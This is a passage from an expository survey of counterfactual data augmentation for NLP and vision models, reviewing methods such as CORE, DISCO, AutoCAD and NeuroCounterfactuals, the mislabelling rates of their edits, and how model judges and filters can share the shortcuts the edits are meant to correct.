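The researchers added one generated example for each of the 90,000 training examples in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. As a control, they generated questions in a similar way about random Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of questions for which a T5 reading model gave exactly the right answer.

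| Test | Original data | With random passages | With RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70.9 | 71.1 | 70.2 |
| SQuAD | 80.3 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| HotpotQA | 50.6 | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | 13.7 | 12.9 | 15.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 35.9 | 32.6 | 42.9 |

The control had a similar share of faulty examples and mostly lowered the scores, so the gains on the last three tests come from the choice of passages and answers. The source of the gains is less clear when the model has to find the passage itself. In that setting, RGF raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 26.8% to 32.3%, but questions about random passages produced more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 29.9%.

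The reading model also improved somewhat on edits that people wrote. When it answered a Quoref question correctly, it also answered the experts' edited version correctly 48.9% of the time, up from 44.9%. Break, Perturb, Build had produced no significant gain on the experts' edits of DROP.

### Giving GPT-3 words to work with

RGF relies on a question-answering system's wrong answers, and NLI and sentiment analysis have no direct equivalent. For these tasks, *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) trains a search system to return text that is on a similar subject to the query but would have a different label, whereas an ordinary search system tends to return text that means the same as the query.

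The system uses two BERT encoders, one for queries and one for stored excerpts, which turn text into vectors. The similarity score sim(*q*, *p*) is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Each training case consists of an example *q*, a counterfactual version *p*⁺ and a paraphrase *p*⁻. With a single paraphrase, the loss is

L = −log [ e^sim(*q*,*p*⁺) / (e^sim(*q*,*p*⁺) + e^sim(*q*,*p*⁻)) ]

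If the system scores the paraphrase 4 and the counterfactual 2, the loss is 2.13. If the scores are reversed, it is 0.13. Training therefore pushes paraphrases away and pulls counterfactuals closer. For film reviews, the counterfactuals were the 1,700 written by Kaushik and colleagues' workers. MultiNLI already has a hypothesis for each label under the same premise, so nobody had to write new ones.

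One MultiNLI example has the premise "this is my first call because i just got my password" and the hypothesis "I just got my password, I've never called before." The label is "entailment", and CORE has to change it to "contradiction":

1. The query encoder turns the premise and hypothesis into one vector. The program compares it with the vectors of about seven million excerpts from NLI datasets, Wikipedia and the source texts of MultiNLI.
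2. Another model reads the query together with each of the best matches and ranks them again. One result is "I have initiated multiple calls myself."
3. The program removes punctuation, determiners and conjunctions. The remaining list includes "initiated", "multiple" and "calls".
4. The program writes a prompt for GPT-3. The prompt explains that the hypothesis is "definitely True" given the premise, and asks for a small number of changes that make it "definitely False", using one or two words from the list. It also contains four edits made by people as demonstrations.
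5. GPT-3 returns "I've initiated multiple calls before."
6. The program adds the premise and the new hypothesis to the training data with the label "contradiction". Nobody checks it.

The label is right, because a first call can't come after several others. But GPT-3 used three words from the list and dropped the password. Without the list, it wrote "I just got my password, I've called many times before", which is closer to the original.

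Other CORE edits produce examples with wrong labels. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that many border collie breeders object to the dog industry's emphasis on appearance rather than behaviour. The hypothesis is that breeders "don't like that the dog industry cares so much on personality", which MultiNLI labels "entailment", apparently by mistake. CORE changed "personality" to "looks" and "Border collie breeders" to "Most border collie breeders". The new hypothesis roughly restates the premise, but it was added to the data as a contradiction. In samples they checked by hand, Dixit and colleagues found wrong labels on 41% of the edited reviews and 40% of the edited NLI pairs.

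The edits still helped. The researchers edited 1,700 IMDb reviews (7% of the training set) and added about 9,500 edited NLI pairs (3% of MultiNLI), then trained DeBERTa, a successor to RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy (%) on two sentiment datasets from other sources and on HANS.

| Added training data | SST-2 | Twitter | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.6 | 75.3 | 68.2 |
| ordinary new examples | 73.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
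| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 88.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| CORE edits | 90.8 | 78.1 | 72.6 |

The ordinary examples were Amazon film reviews for sentiment and, for NLI, pairs that GPT-3 had written and people had labelled. The paper's introduction describes CORE's largest gains, 6.2 points for sentiment and 4.5 for NLI, as improvements over standard augmentation, but the results show that they are improvements over no augmentation. Compared with adding ordinary new examples, CORE scores 17.6 points higher on SST-2 and 1.7 higher on HANS.

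Retrieval made little difference to some sentiment scores (on Yelp reviews, GPT-3 did slightly better without it) but a large difference on HANS. Training the search system also mattered. When Dixit and colleagues replaced the trained system with a simple word-matching search and kept the same GPT-3 editor, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, well below the score with no edits. They report only overall accuracy on HANS, so a general shift towards or away from the answer "entailment" could explain part of these differences, as with Tailor's swaps.

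### Refilling the words that decide the label

CORE leaves the location of the change to GPT-3. AutoCAD (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which is designed to work on any text classification task, uses a classifier to select the words to change. One of its examples pairs the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" with the hypothesis "The men riding together", labelled "entailment".

1. RoBERTa, trained on the original data, classifies the example. For each word, the program computes how strongly a small change in the word's vector would affect the score of the correct label. If *g*(*t*ᵢ) is this gradient, the word's importance is ‖*g*(*t*ᵢ)‖ / Σⱼ ‖*g*(*t*ⱼ)‖.
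2. The program replaces the most important words with blanks.
3. A T5 model receives the remaining text and a new label, and fills the blanks. For "contradiction" it can produce "The men riding horses", and for "neutral" it can produce "The men are professionals". It can also change the premise, for example to "A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe."
4. RoBERTa classifies the result, and the program keeps it if the prediction matches the new label.

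T5 learns to fill the blanks with the original words when given the original label, so it may ignore the label and restore the same words when given a new one. Wen and colleagues discourage this with unlikelihood training, which Tailor also uses. Unlikelihood training raised the share of edits that flipped the label from 42% to 69%.

This method's weak point is that RoBERTa learned from the data that contains the shortcuts. Suppose it predicts "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not". The gradients will mark "not" as important, T5 may remove it, and RoBERTa may classify the result as an entailment even if it isn't one. Training on such an example would strengthen the shortcut. Wen and colleagues try to limit the problem by editing only examples that RoBERTa classifies correctly, but a shortcut usually gives the correct answer on training data. The words selected using gradients also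 matched human choices only moderately, with an F1 of 0.46.

On balance, the edits improved accuracy. The researchers edited each of 20,000 SNLI examples once. Adding these edits raised BERT's average accuracy on six challenge sets and other datasets from 60.4% to 68.4%, compared with 65.4% for human-written edits. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that BERT picked up from the stronger model that filtered its data. When the same type of RoBERTa served as both filter and final model, the average rose only from 75.1% to 78.3%, almost the same as with human edits (78.1%).

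BERT also improved on some cases of the negation error. Given a premise about a cook "smiling away from the camera", it had classified "A woman not paying attention to the camera" as a contradiction. After training with AutoCAD's edits, it classified the same sentence as an entailment.

### Generating many edits and keeping a few

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) takes a more wasteful approach, trying every phrase in an SNLI premise because nobody knows beforehand which one can change the answer. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and the program replaces one phrase at a time with a blank. It then prompts GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible.

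A first filter throws out edits that copy the prompt or repeat parts of the premise or hypothesis. It also removes edits that make the two sentences overlap heavily or flip the label with a common negation word. This is a direct guard against two well-known shortcuts, which AutoCAD lacks. A large DeBERTa model, the teacher, then scores each remaining edit:

Δ = p(*l′* | *P′*, *H*) − p(*l′* | *P*, *H*)

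Here *P* and *P′* are the old and new premises, *H* is the hypothesis and *l′* is the intended label. If the teacher gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.04 before the edit and 0.91 after it, Δ is 0.87. If the probability before the edit is 0.60 instead, Δ is 0.31, and the edit is weaker evidence of a real change.

Crowd workers labelled a sample of 510 surviving edits without seeing the originals. The intended label was right for 83.1% of them, compared with 82.6% for the pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote. DISCO did worse than people at turning entailments into contradictions (79% against 86%) and better at the reverse (92% against 82%). Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often produced a neutral pair when asked for a contradiction, because it added new details instead of denying old ones, which people could do by writing "not".

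They trained RoBERTa on 100,000 SNLI examples with and without edits and evaluated it on seven robustness tests (including HANS and Naik and colleagues' stress tests) and three datasets from other sources. The table gives plain averages of their accuracy figures (%).

| Training data | Examples | Robustness tests | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of SNLI | 100,000 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| all of SNLI | 549,367 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
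| part of SNLI, with human edits | 108,330 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| part of SNLI, with DISCO | 165,418 | 79.9 | 79.5 |

Chen and colleagues report a larger gain on the robustness tests, from 71.0% to 77.5%, so they must have weighted the tests differently. With either weighting, more SNLI data would not have had the same effect. Human edits look far more efficient, since adding about 8,000 examples produced a gain of three points, compared with five points for DISCO's 65,000.

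The gain on other datasets may be inflated, because two of the three are difficult subsets of MultiNLI and the teacher had trained on MultiNLI. By choosing which edits to keep, the teacher could have passed on some of what it learned there. Testing a teacher trained only on SNLI would settle this, but Chen and colleagues did not do so, and they note that the cost of prompting GPT-3 limited how many parts of the method they could test separately.

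DISCO also improved consistency. On pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' workers wrote, RoBERTa got both examples right 64.1% of the time, up from 59.1%. Training on human edits from the same collection gave 63.6%.

### Abandoning the small edit

The usual definition of a counterfactual example requires a small change. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small changes often produce unnatural text and miss what makes a sentence positive or negative. One customer began a review with "Unfortunately" because they had to rent a Dreamcast to play the game, but they were eager to buy the PS2 version even though they had already finished it. Wang and Culotta's antonym program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" and labelled the result negative, although the customer was still eager to buy the game.

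NeuroCounterfactuals writes a new sentence about the same things:

1. A program links phrases such as "Dreamcast" and "PS2" to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. Most of these phrases are nouns, so they carry the subject of the sentence and little of its sentiment.
2. It picks one of two versions of GPT-2, one trained only on positive sentences and the other only on negative ones.
3. GPT-2 continues from the first word of the original, or from its longest neutral opening, and has to use the linked phrases.

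The search for a sentence *y* maximises p(*y*|*x*) − λ Σⱼ(1 − *C*ⱼ), where *x* is the opening and *C*ⱼ is 1 if the *j*th required phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't. With a large λ, a slightly less probable sentence that contains every required phrase scores higher than one that leaves a phrase out. Given the neutral opening, the negative GPT-2 kept most of the customer's sentence but ended it with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". Given only the first word, it generated "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version."

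Howard and colleagues added the versions with neutral openings to about 8,000 sentences from IMDb reviews and trained RoBERTa. Accuracy was as follows (%):

| Added training data | IMDb contrast sets | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9 | 90.4 | 77.9 |
| Wang and Culotta's substitutions | 89.7 | 90.9 | 77.1 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 90.9 | 92.2 | 78.8 |
| human edits | 95.2 | 92.0 | 81.3 |

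In a sample of 50 sentences from the data that produced these gains, only about half had changed sentiment. Some of the failures may have had no clear sentiment, which would do less damage than a label opposite to the true sentiment.

The best edits seem to change more than one word but stay related to the original sentence. Accuracy on the contrast sets was 89.3% when Howard and colleagues chose the version of each sentence most similar to the original, and 88.4% when they chose the least similar. Removing the required phrases lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

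### Diversity, closeness and control

A varied set of edits is less likely to create a new shortcut, such as "an added 'not' means contradiction". A close edit makes it clear which change altered the label. Control lets a researcher request the kind of edit needed to correct a known error. The five methods balance variety, closeness and control differently.

| Method | What stays fixed | What can change | Faulty examples in human checks |
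|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | the new answer and its passage, once found | the whole question | 25% |
| CORE | the target label and a list of suggested words | any part of the review or hypothesis | 40–41% |
| AutoCAD | the target label and all unimportant words | the words the classifier relies on | – |
| DISCO | the target label, the hypothesis and most of the premise | one phrase of the premise | 17% |
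| NeuroCounterfactuals | the target sentiment and the main nouns | everything else | about 50% |

Retrieved words made GPT-3's edits more varied. Without them, about 15% of its edits on MultiNLI were negations, compared with 7% of CORE's. But CORE changed the text more than people did. On a scale where 0 means no change, its edited reviews were 0.51 away from the originals, while human edits were 0.16 away. Dixit and colleagues also report that CORE does better than people on self-BLEU, a measure of diversity. However, they compute it between each edit and its original, so it mostly reflects how much text CORE changes.

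They also used 200 MultiNLI examples to test whether retrieved sentences help people write more varied edits. The edits written with retrieved sentences were further from the originals, but some of the difference may be due to who wrote them. Crowd workers did poorly with the retrieved sentences, so the researchers gave that version of the task to computer science graduate students.

Unlike Tailor, none of the five lets a user ask for a change of tense or a swap of subject and object. CORE comes closest, because anyone can edit its prompt or its word list. RGF gives the least control over the type of edit. Half of its edits changed who or what the question was about and 30% changed what was asked about that subject, but only 1% were negations. A user who wanted a set of negations would have to generate many questions and discard nearly all of them.

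Automatically labelled edits can also be less useful for training than edits labelled by people. Dixit and colleagues compared CORE, which labels its edits automatically, with Polyjuice, whose edits people had labelled. They trained models on 4,000 SST-2 sentences plus 2,000 edits from one of the two methods. Accuracy on IMDb contrast sets was 84.7% with Polyjuice's edits and 80.2% with CORE's. Polyjuice had an advantage in this comparison because its own training data included expert-written contrast sets, while CORE's search system had never trained on SST-2.

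### Editing a caption and its image

Counterfactual examples for models that connect text and images need two matching edits. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, start from a caption such as "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand" and proceed as follows:

1. A language model suggests replacements for each noun. The program keeps captions that are similar to the original but not too similar, then picks the most natural one, here with "toy" instead of "remote".
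2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws a picture for each caption. Left to itself, it might also change the child's face, clothes and room. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt prevents much of this by making the two pictures share part of the internal process that links words to regions of the image.
3. The program makes 100 such pairs with different amounts of sharing. It uses CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors in the same space, to choose the pair in which the change between the images best matches the change between the captions.

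This produced 34,820 images with captions. Human annotators saw each image with both captions and chose the correct one for 73% of the images. They were correct for 79% of the images generated from original captions and 67% of those generated from edited ones. Accuracy may be lower for edited captions because the sharing can stop the second image from changing enough.

Le and colleagues report that training CLIP on these pairs improved its results on several datasets from other sources. They also found that the images annotators had matched to the wrong caption did not harm training, so removing them brought little benefit. Similarly, training with CORE and NeuroCounterfactuals worked despite many faulty examples. Mislabelled examples are a bigger problem in a test set, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

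### Prompting general models

CORE and DISCO used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI retired in January 2024, so nobody can repeat either experiment exactly. Their error rates apply to that model and are not estimates for current ones. NeuroCounterfactuals and AutoCAD used GPT-2 and T5, which are older and much weaker.

Later models follow instructions well enough that researchers can often leave out the demonstrations. In this zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains the example, its current label, the desired label and a request for a minimal change. DISCO had already used a version of this method. GPT-3 needed no demonstrations when it was given the text on both sides of the blank, and Chen and colleagues found the results cheaper and more varied.

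*FitCF* (2025) combines zero-shot prompting with AutoCAD's idea of locating the important words. An attribution method estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction, and a language model edits the text guided by the words that contributed most. FitCF then checks which edits flip the label and uses those as demonstrations in a new prompt, so it doesn't need the human-written demonstrations that CORE required. The quality of the edits depended on how faithfully the attribution method reflected the classifier's behaviour, so locating the important words accurately still matters with a stronger editor.

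General models can also edit text in languages that have no specialized editor like Polyjuice or Tailor. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that edits made in English and then translated were more likely to flip the label than edits written directly in the other language, but the translated edits changed more of the text.

A general model can make a new type of edit from a sentence of instructions instead of a new training set. The instructions do not guarantee that the label is right, and a person or a program still has to decide which errors the edits should target.

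## Checking that generated examples carry the right label

An edit that is supposed to flip the correct answer can fail by changing words that don't affect that answer. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, to make sexist sentences non-sexist. The model changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still sexist.

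A generated example can also be ambiguous, so that neither the original label nor the target label clearly fits. In *Truth or Twist?*, Llama3-70B had to turn a baseball report into business news. It kept the pitcher and both teams but wrote that the pitcher struck out "14 deals" and ended a losing streak "in the stock market".

Other edits flip the label but also change something else. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) found that when GPT-4 made positive text negative, it often made the tone harsh or exaggerated, especially in text that mixed languages. A classifier trained on such edits might miss mild criticism.

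### Where the label comes from

There are four common ways to label an edited example, and each invites a different kind of error.

| Source of the label | Typical error |
|---|---|
| a rule | the same mistake wherever the rule's assumptions fail |
| the prompt | the generator doesn't make the requested change, but the example gets the new label anyway |
| a second model | the label reflects that model's own shortcuts |
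| people | annotators disagree on unclear cases or react to a conspicuous word |

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents FIZLE, a zero-shot method that relies on the prompt to get the right label. In one version, a language model first lists the words that led a classifier to its label, then changes as few of them as possible to get a different label.

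Bhattacharjee and colleagues use counterfactual edits to explain a classifier's decisions, so an edit succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction. For data augmentation, the edit has to change the correct label. The neutral pairs that RoBERTa classified as contradictions after Polyjuice negated the hypothesis would count as successful explanations, but adding them to the training data as contradictions would train the model to make the same error.

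The generator's own ability is another limit. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found that language models did poorly at writing counterfactuals for complex tasks such as relation extraction (working out how two named things are related), partly because they were not good at the tasks themselves. Gardner and colleagues worried about the same circularity, though their concern was the tested model rather than the generator.

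### Taking the requested label on trust

Sen and colleagues measured the effect of leaving labels unchecked. They took sexist and hateful posts for which people had already written label-flipping edits, generated new edits of the same posts with Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, and assumed that every edit had flipped the label. This assumption puts Polyjuice at a disadvantage, because its developers expected people to label its output, but it shows what full automation would produce.

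Two of the researchers then labelled 600 of the automatic edits without seeing the originals. The assumed label was wrong for 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits. For ChatGPT's edits, the figures were 14% and 42%, which implies that nearly 80% of the sexism edits and 84% of the hate speech edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 combined had the wrong label.

Sen and colleagues conclude that these two generators changed too little, but the size of the edit can't be the whole explanation. On the sexism data, people changed an average of 2.4 words, Flan-T5 changed 2.6 and ChatGPT changed 11.6. People flipped the label with edits about the same size as Flan-T5's by choosing the right words.

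The researchers also trained RoBERTa on each kind of edit, keeping the total amount of data the same, and tested it on several datasets from other sources. Human edits worked best for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best for sexism. Models trained on ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to those trained on human edits, while those trained on edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly. Edits made up half of the hate speech training data, so about 21% of all the labels were wrong with ChatGPT and about 42% with either of the other two.

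*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that hate speech detectors trained on language-model edits can outperform those trained on human edits. It argues that minimal human edits may leave offensive content in place, in which case the human labels are wrong too.

### Filters that share the shortcut

A second model can filter out some mislabeled examples, as in AutoCAD and DISCO. But if that model relies on the shortcut that the edits are meant to correct, it will also discard correctly labeled examples that contradict the shortcut.

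Take an invented filter for NLI that answers "contradiction" for 90% of hypotheses containing a negation, whatever the premise, and answers the rest correctly. It receives 120 edited pairs, all with a negation in the hypothesis:

| Edited pairs | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| contradictions, correctly labelled | 60 | 60 |
| entailed or neutral, correctly labelled | 40 | 4 |
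| neutral, wrongly labelled "contradiction" | 20 | 18 |
| share labelled "contradiction" | 67% | 95% |
| share with a wrong label | 17% | 22% |

The filter discards 36 of the 40 pairs that could teach a model that negation doesn't imply contradiction. It keeps nearly all of the wrong labels, because they fit the shortcut that negation means contradiction. As a result, negation predicts the label better after filtering, and a larger proportion of the labels are wrong.

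A stricter confidence threshold wouldn't help if the filter is most confident when it uses the shortcut. A vote among several models trained on the same data wouldn't help either, since they have probably all learned the same shortcut.

Sen and colleagues used a related score to look for wrong labels. It measures how much the text helps a trained model predict a given label. A negative score means that the text makes the label look less likely. The sentence about men being "less willing" to take risks, labelled "not sexist", scored −1.91. But a correctly labelled example that contradicts the model's shortcut would also get a low score, so it is better to have a person check low-scoring examples than to delete them automatically.

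### Which models make reliable judges

If a filter's training data is the source of the problem, a model that never trained on that data might make a better judge. *Truth or Twist?* compared several kinds of judge with human labels. Five Qwen and Llama models used FIZLE and a similar prompting method, FLARE, to edit examples from the datasets AG News (news topic), SST-2 (sentiment) and SNLI. Ninety native English speakers then labelled 45 edits from each combination of generator, method and dataset, with at least two people per edit.

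The measure was the label flip rate, the share of edits whose new label differs from the original:

LFR = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙(*y′* ≠ *y*)

Here *N* is the number of edits, *y* is the original label, *y′* is the judge's label for the edit, and 𝟙 is 1 if *y* and *y′* differ and 0 otherwise. An edit meant to turn sports into business counts as a success even if the judge calls it world news. For each combination, the researchers noted which judge's flip rate was closest to the human rate and which was furthest from it. For each kind of judge, they then divided the number of times it was closest by the number of times it was furthest.

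| Judge | Closest-to-furthest ratio |
|---|---|
| unrelated to the generator, not fine-tuned on the dataset | 2.17 |
| same architecture as the generator, fine-tuned on a stronger model's output | 0.83 |
| unrelated to the generator, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.54 |

The judges fine-tuned on the dataset, BERT and RoBERTa, generally had the highest accuracy on ordinary examples but matched human judgments least well on edited ones. Shared shortcuts would produce this pattern, although the study did not test for particular shortcuts.

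Even the best judges differed from the human results by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Judges usually counted too many flips on SST-2 and too few on AG News, so no single correction would fix both. In one set of SST-2 edits, people found that 62% had changed sentiment, while the model that wrote the edits labeled 86% as changed.

The human labels are also questionable, since they implausibly imply that every SNLI edit flipped the answer, for all five generators and both methods. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Leaving SNLI out makes little difference, though. Even with the closest judge chosen separately for each AG News and SST-2 sample, the gap still averages about 21 points. A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses overall rates, so a judge could match the human flip rate exactly while disagreeing about which edits had flipped the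 answer.

*Truth or Twist?* offers little support for its further claim that judges whose labels agree more with people's produce better training data. The researchers trained BERT on 500 original examples, with or without FIZLE's edits of them, using labels from each judge in turn. On the ordinary AG News and SST-2 tests, the fine-tuned judges' labels gave the highest accuracy for nine of the ten combinations of generator and dataset. These judges had learned from the full datasets, so their labels may have passed on some of that knowledge.

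On the AG News edits that people had labelled, the model trained without edits got 31% right. All 35 models trained with edits did worse, at 24% to 30%. Random guessing among the four topics would give about 25%. On the SST-2 edits, training with edits raised accuracy from 52% to as much as 60%. The study is decent evidence that a judge should not have trained on the target dataset, but weak evidence that a better judge leads to a more robust model. The judges were open models from before mid-2025, so the size of the gap may not hold for current ones.

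### When imperfect edits still help

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) ask how many faulty edits a training set can contain before the edits stop helping. They mainly use beer and hotel reviews, which have separate ratings for aspects such as smell and taste. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a model predicting the smell rating can use comments about taste as a shortcut.

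One of their examples is "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." A model called a selector picks the sentence that seems to determine the label. The program replaces it with another sentence and flips the label from positive to negative. Three possible results are:

- "It smells terrible. It tastes fantastic." This is the intended edit, and it separates smell from taste.
- "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible." The label is wrong, and the example strengthens the shortcut.
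- "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." This makes no sense, but it does much less harm, because it no longer links taste to the label.

Let *X*₁ be the smell comment, *X*₂ the taste comment and *Y* the smell label. The selector's error rate α is the probability that it picks *X*₂ instead of *X*₁. The other quantity, β, is the probability that the inserted sentence is about smell and matches the new label. After the edited reviews join the originals, Plyler and Chi's formulas reduce to

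P′(*Y*|*X*₁) = *w* P(*Y*|*X*₁) + (1 − *w*) P(*Y*)

P′(*Y*|*X*₂) = (1 − *w*) P(*Y*|*X*₂) + *w* P(*Y*)

where *w* = (1 − α + β)/2. With perfect edits, α is 0 and β is 1, so *w* is 1. Smell then predicts the label as well as before, and taste doesn't predict it at all.

The edits count as helpful if they remove more information about the label from the taste comments than from the smell comments. Plyler and Chi measure this information as mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another.

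In one of their cases, the label agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time and with the taste comment 85% of the time, and positive and negative labels are equally common. The selector starts with α = 0.27. The formulas give the following results for different values of β:

| Training data | Label agrees with smell | Label agrees with taste | Information gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90% | 85% | 0.14 |
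| with edits, β = 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 0.13 |
| with edits, β = 0.73 | 79% | 59% | 0.24 |
| with edits, β = 0.9 | 83% | 56% | 0.32 |

The selector picks the wrong sentence more than a quarter of the time in all three edited versions. The edits still help if the inserted sentences are usually about smell, but do slight harm if only half are. Plyler and Chi use the term "error budget" for the amount of selector error that the data can absorb. For their own procedure they assume that β = 1 − α, which makes the budget about 37%.

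A wider gap should make it easier to train a selector that finds the right sentence, so they repeat the process:

1. Train a selector on the current data.
2. Use it to edit the original reviews, taking the new sentences from reviews with the opposite label.
3. Combine the edited reviews with originals and return to the first step.

They stop when another round of training no longer improves the selector. To raise β, they take new sentences only from the 10% of correctly classified reviews on which the model was most confident.

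If the second selector in the example has an error rate of 10%, the label will agree with smell 86% of the time and with taste only 53.5% of the time, which makes the third selector's task even easier. But if the first selector's error rate is above a certain threshold, the same loop leads the selectors to settle on taste instead, and nothing outside the loop corrects them. The method also assumes that the right feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does, which may be false when the shortcut is strong.

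Plyler and Chi measured how often the selected sentence was one people had marked as relevant. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the final column.

| Aspect | No edits | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| beer: appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| beer: smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| beer: palatability | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
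| hotel: location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| hotel: service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

The smell and location results are convincing, but the gains for palatability and cleanliness are well within the variation between runs. On another set of restaurant reviews written by a language model, two runs settled on comments about food and the third on a different aspect, as one would expect if the loop's outcome depends on its starting point. These scores measure only which sentences the selector used. Plyler and Chi do not report whether the final models classified reviews from other sources more accurately.

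Swapping whole sentences works well for reviews because they are often lists of separate remarks. It would rarely work for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

### Wrong labels in training data and in test sets

A model can learn from training data with many wrong labels if the errors are random. With two possible labels, the correct one remains more common for each kind of example as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This may be why training with CORE's edits and COCO-Counterfactuals worked despite many faulty examples. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous even when there are fewer of them, because a model can learn them as a rule, as RoBERTa probably did with LIT's grammar-based edits.

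In a test set, even scattered label errors distort the result. If 42% of the labels are wrong, as with ChatGPT's hate speech edits, a perfect classifier would score 58% accuracy. Label errors reduce consistency more than accuracy. With three edits per set and only 10% of labels wrong at random, a perfect classifier's consistency would be 73%.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern can make a worse model outscore a better one. Suppose the same generator produced the training and test edits and mislabelled 10% of both in the same way. A model that had learned the generator's mistakes could score 100%, while a model that labelled every edit correctly would score 90%. Retraining would then seem to have corrected the model, even though it had taught it to repeat the generator's mistakes.

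Checking a sample gives only a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. If people find 10 wrong labels among 100 edited examples, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 17%, and they still don't know which of the unchecked labels are wrong. That estimate may be enough to decide whether to use the examples for training, but in a test set people need to check every example that counts towards the score, as they did for Polyjuice's contrast sets.

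## Finding the model's errors and aiming the edits at them

Most generators edit whatever examples they receive, with no information about which kinds of input the model gets wrong. In Wu and colleagues' pilot study, random Polyjuice edits seemed no more useful for NLI than ordinary examples, so the researchers chose which words to blank out themselves. Other systems automate more of that choice with a loop:

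1. Find a group of inputs on which the model often fails.
2. Describe what they have in common.
3. Generate labelled examples of that kind.
4. Retrain the model on them.
5. Test it again and look for the next failing group.

### Error tables for driving images

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of this loop for squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in pictures of roads. A program pastes one to three cars onto a road scene. Fourteen settings determine the result, including the background, the cars' positions and the brightness. Because the program places the cars, every picture comes with the correct answer. A picture counts as a failure if squeezeDet's precision (the share of its detections that are real cars) or recall (the share of real cars it detects) is below 75%.

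Each failure becomes a row in an error table, which records details such as the car model, the scene and the brightness. The program then counts which combinations of car and scene occur most often, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the numerical settings vary most. In a set of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the others facing towards it. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that squeezeDet misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

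That conclusion is shaky because the table contains only failures. We can't tell much from thirteen cases without knowing how many similar pictures squeezeDet got right. The numerical analysis is also confusing, because Dreossi and colleagues first say that a large weight marks a setting that hardly matters, then take large weights for position and brightness to mean that squeezeDet is sensitive to both.

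The patterns still helped the program find more failures. The table shows how many each sampling method found in 10,000 tries.

| Sampling method | Failures |
|---|---|
| random, with a minimum distance between pictures | 96 |
| random | 103 |
| Halton sequence, which spreads samples evenly over the settings | 287 |
| guided by the error table | 329 |

Using the error table tripled the yield compared with random sampling. But the Halton sequence did nearly as well without using any information about errors, so better coverage alone may provide most of the improvement.

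SqueezeDet scored about 98% for both precision and recall on ordinary test pictures, but 64% for precision and 76% for recall on a mixed set of failures. Adding 750 randomly found failures to its 1,500 training pictures raised these scores to 77% and 88%, while cropping, flipping and blurring existing pictures raised them only to 70% and 81%. Adding 250 pictures found using the error table also raised them to 77% and 88%. But in a separate experiment, 255 randomly found failures worked about as well as 750, so the error table may not be why 250 pictures were enough.

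Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop with random sampling. Finding enough failures took 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. Failures were evidently getting rarer, at least among the pictures this program can make. All the training and test pictures were synthetic, so the experiment does not show whether squeezeDet performed better on real roads.

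### A person and a language model search together

Sentences have no short list of settings that a program can vary, so AdaTest, introduced in Ribeiro and Lundberg's *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), divides the search between a person and a language model. The language model proposes tests, and the person checks and organises them. This feedback steers the language model towards better tests. Once the search has turned up enough errors, someone fixes them, for example by fine-tuning the tested model, and the search resumes. As Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022) explains, the tests are effectively labelled data, so they can be used both to diagnose errors and to train the model.

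Ribeiro and Lundberg report that, in experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding errors than existing approaches did, and helped them fix errors without adding new ones.

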